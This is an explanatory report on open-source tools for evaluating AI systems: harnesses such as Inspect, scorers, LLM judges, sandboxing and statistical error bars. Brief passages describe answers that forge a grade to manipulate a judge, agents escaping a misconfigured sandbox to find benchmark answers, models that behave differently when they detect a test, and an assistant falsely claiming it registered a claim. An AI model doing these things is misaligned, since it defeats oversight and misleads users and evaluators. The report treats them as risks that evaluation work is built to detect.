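# Open-source evaluation of AI systems: the tools, how organisations use them, and how far the results transfer

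## What an AI evaluation is made of, and what makes one open

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what the system does, in order to support a claim or a decision. AI companies evaluate new models to compare them with older ones, and a bank or a hospital may evaluate a product before its staff rely on it. Most of these systems now run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Many of the tools for testing them are public, so anyone can download sets of questions with answers, marking instructions, software that runs the tests, and written guidance on evaluation. These save an organisation a good deal of work, but a score someone else obtained with them may not hold for the product the organisation plans to use.

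### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that answers customers' questions about a home insurance policy. A search component finds passages in the policy, and a language model writes an answer from them. Before release, the insurer wants to know how often the answers are right.

Its staff first write test items, each of which is a customer's question with a reference answer. One question is "Am I covered if a pipe bursts while I am away for six weeks?", and the reference answer, from a claims specialist, is "No, cover for water damage stops after 30 days without an occupant." The model receives a prompt, which is the whole text that the assistant assembles from standing instructions ("answer only from the policy"), the passages from the search, and the customer's question. The system under test is everything between question and answer, which here means the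 model, the instructions, the search component, the policy document and any filters on inputs or outputs.

A scorer, either a person or a program, compares each answer with the reference and gives it a mark, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If 174 of 200 answers earn a 1, the aggregate score is 87%. Whether 87% is enough depends on the acceptance criterion, the minimum score the insurer set before testing. If the criterion was 95%, the assistant is not ready. The harness is the software that sends out the items, collects the answers, applies the scorer and keeps a transcript of what the system read, wrote and did on each item.

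The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares the arrangement to a school exam in which the items are the question paper, the scorer is the teacher, and the criterion is the passing mark. IMDA calls the scorer an "evaluator", while *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls the scorer a "grader" and an item a "task". Anthropic also has a term for each attempt at an item, "trial", because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run.

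The scorer is usually the hardest part to get right. "No, not after day 30" and "Cover lapses once the house has stood empty for a month" are both correct, but a program that looks for matching words would reject at least one of them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Evaluators work around this in three ways. They can turn the questions into multiple choice, which a program can mark exactly, but customers don't ask questions in that form. They can use a language model as the scorer (an LLM judge), but judges have their own biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Or they can pay people to read all the answers.

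If the assistant can also register a claim, it is an agent, a system that uses tools over several steps. Evaluators should then score the result of its actions rather than its closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

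The statement "the assistant is 87% accurate" combines several decisions in one number. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how product teams evaluate LLM products, separates four of them. The construct is the quality the team cares about, such as accuracy or helpfulness. A measurement turns the construct into something observable, such as user ratings, an expert's opinion or a scoring program's output. A metric is a measurement that yields a number by a defined function, so an expert's written opinion is a measurement but not a metric. The criterion is the level that counts as good enough.

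Their example is accuracy as the construct, the F1 score as the way to measure it, and "F1 above 0.95" as the criterion. F1 suits tasks where a system must pick out certain cases. Say the insurer's assistant must pass urgent questions on to a member of staff. Precision (P) is the share of the questions it passed on that really were urgent, recall (R) is the share of urgent questions that it passed on, and

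F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the assistant has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.92, its F1 is 0.954 and it passes, although it misses 8 urgent questions in 100. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, it misses only 4 in 100, but its F1 is 0.9499 and it fails. F1 gives equal weight to a needless handover and a missed emergency, and an insurer might well disagree with that weighting. More careful calculation can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the insurer values.

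The choice of metric can matter just as much when there is only one kind of error. If an assistant gets a question right on 75% of trials, it has about a 98% chance of at least one right answer in three trials, but only about a 42% chance of three right answers. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends using the chance that every trial succeeds, because customers expect a good answer every time.

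Teams often go from a construct to a number without first defining the construct explicitly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that starts with a "background concept", all the meanings a word has, then settles on a "systematized concept", an explicit definition, and only then moves to instruments and measurements. For the insurer, "accurate" might mean that an answer agrees with the policy's wording, or that it leaves the customer with a correct belief about what to do next. An answer that quotes the right clause but omits its exception is accurate only in the first sense. Claims staff and customers can debate the definition without reading any code, while whether the scorer applies it faithfully is a separate, more technical question. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context does not automatically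 carry over to another, so anyone who uses it in a new context has to examine its validity again, and this applies to every public test.

### Testing a model and testing an application

A model test examines a general-purpose model alone, while an application test examines the whole product, including its prompts, data, tools and interface. Most public benchmarks (fixed, shared sets of items with a scoring rule) are model tests, and AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls for shifting effort towards the complete systems that organisations use. One reason is that the same weakness can take different forms in a model and in an application. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of fabrication, which may appear as a false historical fact in a general model and as a non-existent refund policy in a customer-service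 chatbot.

The gap can be large enough to turn a pass into a fail. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without and then with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the design of the insurer's assistant, in which a search component supplies documents for the model to answer from. The documents were five Wikipedia paragraphs per question, and another model judged whether each response was unsafe. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. If the criterion were at most 1% unsafe responses, it would pass when tested alone and fail with the search component attached. Harmful documents explain only a little of the increase. In the 94.7% of cases where the search returned nothing that contained a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9%.

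The size of the gap also depends on the model, so nobody can apply a standard correction to a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1% when the documents were safe. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model alone will probably also be the safest with retrieval, but *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found an exception. It bypassed the search component and tested five small open models with no documents, with a set that included the harmful answer, with a set on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with a random harmless set. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest alone but the least safe with either set of relevant documents. The on-topic documents without the answer made Qwen less safe and one other model slightly less safe, while the other three stayed roughly as safe or became safer. All five models were safest with random documents, so a longer prompt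 cannot fully explain the results. The models in these experiments are small or superseded, so their percentages are weak evidence about products on sale in late 2026. The experiments do show that a safety result for a model alone may not hold once documents are added to its prompt.

An application can also look safer than its model because it refuses too many questions. Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 3.4% alone to 2.2% with safe documents, but in a separate check of how well each model used documents, it refused 22% of harmless questions. An assistant that refused that often would be of little use to an insurer. IMDA therefore recommends testing the components as well as the final output, and points out that an application can give a correct answer even when its search has returned irrelevant documents. The insurer's assistant might answer correctly from what the model learned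 about typical policies, then give wrong answers once the insurer changes a clause.

### What can be open

"Open" can refer to the harness code, the test items, the scoring rubric, the transcripts, the written procedure or the licence, and a publisher can release any of these without the others. The benchmarks on IMDA's recommended list, as of January 2026, differ in how available they are. Microsoft's BIPIA, which tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack a system, is on GitHub. The security company Lakera provides its PINT benchmark on request. The industry consortium MLCommons had published results from a trial version of its benchmark of attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, but not the benchmark itself.

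A score is hard to reproduce when the test questions are public but the evaluation code is not. In one test, the model Mixtral-8x7B answered the same school science questions with two common styles of prompt, and it scored 56.7% with one and 81.3% with the other. A reader who had the questions but not the prompt could not tell which score to expect. Biderman and colleagues, who ran the test, urge researchers always to release their prompts, and to release the exact code wherever possible, because even full prompts leave out details such as how the program extracts an answer from the model's text.

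A published rubric, the written marking scheme, lets outsiders see what counted as right, for instance whether the insurer's assistant lost the mark for omitting an exception. Published transcripts let them mark the answers again without paying to run the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to record the model version, provider, settings and code version alongside transcripts so that they are useful later. An organisation may keep these records without publishing them, especially if they contain customers' data.

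A written evaluation procedure can be open even when every other part of the evaluation is closed. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for public comment, introduced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. An insurer could follow all of it using test items that nobody outside the company sees.

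The licence determines what people may lawfully do with material they can already read. Indira Saravanan and Fraser offer their benchmark for research use, and an insurer would have to check whether testing a commercial product counts as research use. An open test also does not guarantee access to the model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the benchmark's harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Biderman and colleagues point to models, such as Google's PaLM, whose only scores are those the developer chose to publish.

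### The cost of publishing test items

If a developer trains a model on internet text that includes public test items, the model may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Evaluators call this contamination, and researchers have tried to measure it in experiments. A system with web access can also find the answers during the test. A public test also reveals its format, and Biderman and colleagues describe people who tuned models to the exact layout of questions on a popular public leaderboard. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

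Private items are harder to trust, though, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Anthropic describes a mistake that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the scorer checked only one location, an agent could do the work properly and still fail.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a new testing programme that keeps its test data private but publishes its test plans, metrics and results. Organisations submit models, NIST runs them on the data, and it posts every system's results under the name of the organisation that submitted it. Model developers cannot train on the test items, but everyone else has to rely on NIST and the data's owners to ensure that the items are good. The insurer also has to choose whether to publish its test questions. Its 200 questions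 about its own policy are of little use to anyone else, so it loses almost nothing by keeping them private unless a regulator or business partner asks for proof of the score.

### How shared tools arose

Shared harnesses were developed because research groups kept rewriting the same benchmark code. Researchers who published a benchmark usually published code to run it, but each later group rewrote that code for its own models and lost details. Many benchmarks also predate chat models, so they had no original code for testing one. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed. To address this problem, they developed the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the non-profit EleutherAI maintains. It gathers many benchmarks in one library, so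 researchers can report a task name and version number instead of a long description. Stanford University's HELM is a similar library with a prescribed selection of benchmarks, and companies including OpenAI have also released evaluation code.

Governments also began releasing open evaluation tools in 2024. On 10 May, the UK's AI Safety Institute released its harness, Inspect, under an open-source licence. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes it as the first safety-testing platform from a state-backed body to go on general release. Singapore released an open trial version of Moonshot, a toolkit for testing models and applications, on 31 May, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. That November, nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network, whose guidance now directs evaluators to both tools.

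### Three questions about public tools

An insurer considering a public tool has to ask whether it measures well. The tool's documentation and code show how it handles an item and an answer. Statistical theory shows how much a score could change with other questions or another run, and experiments and audits show how the score changes when someone alters the prompt, replaces the judge or finds faulty items.

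Evidence about how organisations use the tools comes from official guidance, interviews, surveys and case reports. Guidance sets out what evaluators should do, while interviews and surveys record what practitioners say they do. Case reports describe what particular organisations did, but are often written by people with a reason to make the work look good.

A result transfers if it holds for the users, documents and stakes of an actual deployment. The theory of external validity helps identify which differences between test and use should matter. The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare test scores with outcomes in use. The insurer would compare its 87% with the share of real customers who got a correct answer, which it can measure only once customers, perhaps a small pilot group, have started using the assistant.

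## What the open-source tools do, according to their documentation and code

Some public tools run benchmarks, some test finished products, some check for security weaknesses, and some help people read transcripts afterwards. Inspect is a good first example because its documentation covers every step between a question and a score. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, develops this harness with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded.

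### One test item's path through Inspect

Suppose the insurer's assistant can now register claims as well as answer questions. In simplified code, an Inspect task to test this might look as follows:

```
task register_claims:
    dataset = rows of claims.csv     # a request, and the claim it should produce
    solver  = agent with the tools search_policy and register_claim
    sandbox = container holding a test copy of the claims database
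    scorer  = compare the database with the expected claim
    trials  = 5 per item
    limit   = 30 messages per trial
```

Every task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation. Each row of the dataset becomes a "sample" (a test item) with an input and a target. For an insurer, the input could be "A pipe burst in my kitchen on 3 March. Please register a claim on policy 1182", and the target a water-damage claim with that date and policy number. A sample can also include files and a set-up script, which the insurer could use to load the customer's policy into the test database.

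The solver produces the answer. It can be a single call to a model or an agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. Inspect has a built-in agent of this kind, but running the same model inside it would not test the insurer's own agent. The insurer's engineers would have to write a solver that passes each request to the real assistant and collects the reply.

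Settings in the solver affect what the score means. One example in the documentation is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent searches a computer for a hidden piece of text (the flag) and may submit up to three answers. The score is the share of flags the agent finds within three guesses, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would do with only one. The message limit in the insurer's task stops an agent that is stuck repeating itself, but it also stops one that just needs more messages to finish.

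Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the assistant calls a tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so a claim the assistant registers for one customer can't affect the test for the next.

If the user doesn't supply a configuration for the containers, Inspect writes one that cuts off network access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page warns that a user's own configuration replaces Inspect's completely, including the line that turns the network off, and that Docker, the usual container software, then allows connections to the internet. An insurer that wrote a configuration just to add its database could accidentally put the agent online, where it may be able to look up the answers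 to a public benchmark. Turning off the container's network also doesn't affect tools that run outside the container, such as Inspect's web search. For riskier tests, the institute offers a plug-in that uses virtual machines, which isolate an agent more strongly, and it advises against relying on a restricted user account to contain a hostile model.

After the scorer has marked the result, Inspect repeats the item as often as the user has asked. It calls each repeat an "epoch" and averages the marks by default, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page lists several alternatives. If the assistant succeeds in c of n trials, the chance that k trials picked at random from them all succeed is

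C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance that at least one of the k succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With four successes in five trials and k = 2, the first formula gives 0.6, the second gives 1, and the plain average is 0.8. All three numbers come from the same five runs, so a reader needs to know which one a table shows.

Finally, Inspect writes a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, it includes the task, the model and its settings, every sample with its output and mark, the overall results, the number of tokens used (a token is a word or part of a word) and any errors. If someone later corrects a mark with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old mark and can record who changed it and why. Unless the user asks for more, Inspect saves the raw messages to and from the model's provider only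 for the first few calls and for calls that fail. The default container image can change when its publisher updates it, so the same task may run in a slightly different environment a few months later. Retrying a failed evaluation runs code named in the log, so logs from strangers call for some caution.

### How scorers turn an output into a mark

No program can reliably determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and each common type of scorer avoids that problem differently.

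EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness can mark a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can add each option to the question in turn and calculate that option's probability. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. For example, a question might ask how long a home can stand empty before cover for water damage stops. If the model gives the correct option, "30 days", a probability of 0.20 and "until you tell us that you have moved out" a probability of 0.13, the harness marks the answer as correct.

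Long options are at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Some scores therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. The logarithms are −1.61 for "30 days" and −2.04 for the longer option. Divided by their lengths of 7 and 41 characters, they become −0.23 and −0.05, so the longer option wins and the same model is now marked wrong on the same question. On other questions, dividing by length turns a wrong answer into a right one.

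This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. NVIDIA's evaluation software includes it for MMLU and similar tests, in a version built to match EleutherAI's. Inspect's usual multiple-choice scorer instead checks whether the option the model chooses in its written reply is correct. Two reports of "accuracy on MMLU" can therefore come from quite different procedures, and only the written reply resembles what a customer would see.

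Matching text is simpler. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* page describes one scorer that requires the whole output to equal the target and another that accepts the target anywhere in the output. If the target is "30 days", the strict scorer rejects the correct answer "Cover stops after 30 days". The lenient one accepts it, but also accepts the wrong answers "Cover does not stop after 30 days" and "Cover stops after 130 days", because both contain "30 days". A third scorer extracts the answer with a search pattern. This works well if the model follows the requested format, but if the pattern is missing, the answer is marked wrong even if its content is correct. Matching suits capture-the-flag exercises, where the flag is an unusual string that an agent is unlikely to produce without finding it.

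A scorer can test computer code written by a model by running it. The documentation of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness includes an example that runs each program with a time limit set to 10 and gives a 1 if the result equals the reference. Suppose the task is to write a function that calculates an insurance payout from a loss and an excess, the part of the loss that the customer bears. One test checks that a loss of £1,000 with an excess of £250 gives a payout of £750. A function that only subtracts the excess from the loss passes this test, but it returns -£150 for a loss of £100. A second test that requires £0 in that case would catch the mistake. The score therefore depends on whether the person writing the tests thought of such cases.

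For agents, the scorer can check the state of the sandbox after the agent has finished. In the insurer's task, it would query the claims database for a claim with the right policy number, date and type. It should also check for entries that shouldn't be there, because a scorer that only checks whether a matching claim exists will give full marks even if the assistant registers the claim twice. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output and drop the rest without raising an error, so a scorer that prints a very large database and searches the text could miss a claim near the top. The institute recommends writing long output to a file and reading the file.

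### What an LLM judge sees

These methods can't easily check whether a reply is clear or answers the question the customer meant to ask, but an LLM judge can attempt it. Inspect's default prompt contains the question, the answer and a criterion, with instructions for the judge to reason first and then end with C for correct or I for incorrect. For the customer whose pipe burst while they were away for six weeks, the criterion might read "The answer must state that cover stopped after 30 days, and must not promise payment."

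According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* page, the judge's prompt includes the original question and the answer by default, but not the conversation in between. If the assistant replies "I have registered your claim" without having done so, the judge cannot detect it. An option adds the conversation to the prompt, but checking the database is still the better test.

By default, Inspect has the model under test mark its own answers if the user doesn't name a judge. An insurer that compared two models this way couldn't tell whether the higher-scoring model was a better assistant or a more generous marker. Users can name the same judge for both models, or set Inspect to stop with an error if they forget to name one.

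An answer might also contain text that could influence the judge, such as a fake ending followed by a fake grade. Inspect's default prompt now surrounds each part with markers that contain a random code, created after the model has answered, so a forged marker can't include it. Inspect also reads only the last grade in the judge's reply. A small drawback of these precautions is that the prompt is different every time, so marking the same log again may not give exactly the same grades. The default prompts are also about 150 tokens longer than in earlier versions, so if a team upgrades Inspect halfway through a comparison, its results won't all be graded in the same way.

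A judge may mark the same borderline answer differently when given an identical prompt, because most providers' default settings add some randomness to the output. Setting this "temperature" to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Inspect can also use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. If one of three judges returns something unreadable and the other two disagree, the item gets no mark. For a panel, Inspect can calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since all three might be biased towards long answers. Checking their accuracy requires a set of answers that people have marked, which also allows a statistical correction for the judge's errors.

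### Items that get no mark

Reports of an accuracy score often leave out how many items went into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* page gives an example with four items, of which one is right, one is wrong, one hits an error during scoring and one gets an unreadable verdict from the judge. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it leaves the last two out of the calculation. (This assumes that the user has told Inspect to carry on after errors. By default it stops at the first one.)

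In Inspect, a model under test that ignores the format a text-matching scorer needs gets a 0, but if the judge model ignores its own required format, the item is left out of the score. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the judge's formatting error isn't evidence against the assistant, but it can change the result. Suppose the judge marks 174 of the insurer's 200 answers right and 16 wrong, and gives no readable verdict on the other 10. Inspect would report 174/190, or 91.6%, while a harness that counted the 10 as failures would report 87%. If the criterion is 90%, the assistant passes in Inspect and fails in the other harness. The missing items may also be unrepresentative, because a judge could be more likely to fail on long or muddled answers.

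Inspect records how many items it scored and how many it couldn't, but it counts them after combining repeated trials. An item with one right answer and one unreadable verdict from the judge counts as fully scored, with a mark of 1. To find out how often the judge failed, users have to look at the individual trials in the log.

### Ready-made evaluations

An insurer that wants to compare models before building anything can use Inspect Evals, a companion library of existing benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reported that it held more than 200 evaluations in June 2026, and Inspect's documentation gave the same figure in November. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer. The page recommends 100 GB of free disk space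 to run everything comfortably. Most evaluations need half a gigabyte of memory, but a few need up to 32 GB.

A benchmark's name doesn't fully identify the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list, which also covers tasks from a separate framework called Harbor, has two versions of DS-1000, a set of a thousand data science problems. One has a model write code, and the other gives the problem to an agent with tools. The list also has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software engineering tasks. According to its description, one of them blocks GitHub and hides the project's version history, where an agent might find the real fix. Without these restrictions, a high score could partly reflect an agent's skill at finding existing fixes.

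Moving a benchmark to a new harness can also change its scores. For RExBench, in which agents extend published AI research, the list includes a comparison of the Harbor version with the original. On one of its two tasks, the same agent succeeded in 100% of runs in Harbor and 66.67% in the original. With three runs each, the difference is a single run, which is weak evidence either way.

Generality Labs accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved and asks everyone else to report problems and upload the logs that demonstrate them. Outsiders can add evaluations they host themselves to a register, but Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these as "fairly minimal". Users are therefore mostly responsible for checking a listed evaluation's items, scorer and licence.

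### Tools for other jobs

The table below compares Inspect with the other main tools. The MIT licence listed for Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (May 2026), and any licences listed for other tools come from their 2025 releases. MIT and Apache 2.0 both allow commercial use and modification. However, they cover the tool's code, and the benchmarks it downloads may have stricter terms.

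| Tool | Developer; licence | What goes in | What comes out | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, Meridian Labs; MIT | Items, solver, scorer | Scores and full logs | Choice of judge, sandbox settings |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI; MIT | A model and task names | Benchmark scores | Whether the benchmarks are relevant |
| HELM | Stanford University; Apache 2.0 | A model and a set of scenarios | Several measures per scenario | How to weigh the measures |
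| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation; Apache 2.0 | A connection to a model or application, and chosen tests | Scores and a report | Local test items, pass marks |
| promptfoo | Promptfoo; MIT | Prompts, systems, test cases with checks | A grid of passes and failures | Writing the cases and checks |
| DeepEval | Confident AI; Apache 2.0 | Test cases and metrics, in Python | Scores, passes and failures | Thresholds, checking the judge |
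| Ragas | Exploding Gradients; Apache 2.0 | Questions, retrieved passages, answers | Scores for search and answers | Whether the documents are right |
| garak | NVIDIA; Apache 2.0 | A model or application to scan | Failure rate for each type of attack | Judging how serious failures are |
| PyRIT | Microsoft; MIT | A target, an attack goal, a scorer | Conversations with marks | Designing the attacks |
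| Petri | Anthropic; MIT | Short descriptions of scenarios | Transcripts with marks for behaviour | Realism, checking the judge |
| Bloom | Anthropic; MIT | A description of one behaviour | Scenarios, and how often the behaviour occurs | Defining the behaviour |
| Inspect Scout | Meridian Labs; open source | Transcripts and scanners | Labels and findings | Checking labels against human ones |
| Transect | UK AI Security Institute; open source | A transcript and a configuration | An interactive report and data tables | Interpreting the run |

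HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, can report measures besides accuracy for each scenario, such as calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness to small changes in wording. The fixed selection of scenarios makes it easier to compare models fairly, but it leaves out the insurer's policy, so HELM is more useful for choosing a model than for approving an assistant.

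For testing the assistant itself, promptfoo and DeepEval are closer to what the insurer needs. Both work like ordinary software tests, which developers run whenever they change something. With promptfoo, the insurer would write a file that lists its questions and the checks for each, such as "contains '30 days'" or a rubric for an LLM judge. DeepEval does much the same in Python. Its metrics have traditionally passed an answer at a score of 0.5 unless the user sets another threshold, so an organisation can adopt that acceptance criterion without having considered it. Moonshot combines ready-made tests with tools for attacking a system by hand, and it has a visual interface for users who don't write code.

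Ragas evaluates systems that search documents before answering. One of its metrics, faithfulness, uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check whether the retrieved passages support each one. If they support three claims out of four, the score is 0.75. Suppose the search finds last year's policy, in which cover stopped after 60 days, and the assistant answers "60 days". The answer is wrong but scores 1, because faithfulness is designed to check only whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The insurer would need a separate test of whether the search finds the right document.

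The security scanners garak and PyRIT send a system inputs meant to make it misbehave. Garak runs a large catalogue of known attacks and applies a detector to each response. PyRIT provides components for longer attacks, in which a language model can adapt each message to the previous reply. According to Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT's scorers return either a true/false result or a number on a scale. Some use a language model, and others search for keywords. A keyword scorer is fast and gives the same result every time, but it may flag a refusal that repeats a dangerous term. One of the audio scorers transcribes the recording and scores the transcript, so it can't detect a threatening tone of voice. A clean scan shows that the attacks in the catalogue failed on that occasion, but a new attack may still work.

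Petri and Bloom automate the search for undesirable behaviour, such as deceiving a user. In Petri, a person describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools and tries to draw out the behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript on a list of qualities. Bloom tests one behaviour at a time. It generates many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them, and reports how often and how strongly the behaviour appears. Both tools rely on language models to run and score the tests, so a score depends on the auditor and the judge as well as on the model under test. If either changes, old and new scores can't be compared. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that the situation is invented. Meridian Labs' *Dish Sandbox* describes an add-on for Petri that makes the set-up more realistic by running agent scaffolds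 inside Inspect's sandboxes.

### Tools for reading transcripts

All these tools can produce more text than anyone has time to read. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* searches transcripts with "scanners", which are either text patterns or questions for a language model. A scanner might look for refusals, a faulty test environment, or signs that the model realised it was being tested. Scout reads logs from Inspect and from several commercial monitoring products, so the insurer could use it on records of real conversations as well as on tests. It can also compare a scanner's labels with those of human readers. This is worth doing because a scanner that uses a language model to assign labels is an LLM judge.

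Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in October 2026, builds on Scout to give an overview of a single long run. The user writes a reusable configuration that describes the task and the kinds of activity to look for. Pilditch and colleagues explain that some scanners then extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used, while others use a language model to classify what the agent was doing. Transect presents the results as a timeline on which every label links to the passage it is based on.

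Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, tried the tool on an evaluation in which agents did AI research and generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed the agents mostly running operations and writing up a manuscript, with little sign of a sustained period of generating hypotheses, which a final score would not have revealed. The finding rests partly on a language model's labels, and the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Transect* (2026), warns that these can be wrong or misleading. A reviewer can use the links to check a label, but someone still has to choose which labels to check.

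### What the code cannot settle

The insurer can find out exactly what a tool computes by reading its documentation and code. It is harder to tell whether the resulting number measures what its name suggests, and even a program without bugs can produce a misleading number.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With the same scaffold, the newer model was 6.5 percentage points behind on the public leaderboard. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reran the benchmark, found a gap of 11.4 points, and used its transcript tool, Docent, to look for the reason. The newer model had run out of time on 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one. It tended to start long jobs, such as training a model or installing large packages,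 and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

The last comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, so it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall. It does suggest that the score, which most readers would take as a measure of skill, partly measured speed under a time limit the agents didn't know about. A reader of the scorer's code could not have found a fault in it. Whether a good but slow agent should fail depends on how long its users can wait.

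## What statistics says a score can support

Even if the scorer works perfectly and measures the right thing, a score partly depends on luck. If the insurer's staff had written a different 200 questions, or run the same 200 again, the assistant would probably have scored slightly more or less than 87%. Statistics can estimate how much the score would vary, provided the questions resemble a random draw from a larger set the insurer cares about.

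### The margin of error of a pass rate

Suppose an early version of the assistant answered 160 of the 200 questions correctly, a pass rate of 80%. The standard error (SE) is an estimate of how much the rate would typically vary from one random set of 200 questions to another. For a pass rate p on n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the score, so it is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

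The later version, with 174 right answers, has an interval from 82.3% to 91.7%. It clearly misses a criterion of 95%, but the test can't show whether it meets one of 90%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items next to every score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, and it works badly for small tests. If an assistant passes all 20 items of a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025)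 reports simulations of 80,000 small tests with known true pass rates. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests did worse. One alternative the paper recommends is the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 160 out of 200, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, which is close to the interval from the standard formula.

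### Related items and repeated answers

The formula treats every item as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the insurer's 200 questions are really 40 questions, each worded in five ways. If the assistant misreads a clause, it will probably fail all five versions. The correlation within such a cluster, ρ, is 0 if the result on one version tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if all five always get the same mark. With m items in each cluster, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

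1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 questions are then worth about 67 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5.5 points to 9.6.

Analysts can also calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results, by adding up how much the scores on items in each cluster vary together. Miller did this for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got a standard error three times as large as the simple formula's. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

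Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a good number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a simple 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. A method that allows for clusters raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. Qiu got much closer to 95% by estimating ρ from earlier results on other templates and widening the interval to match.

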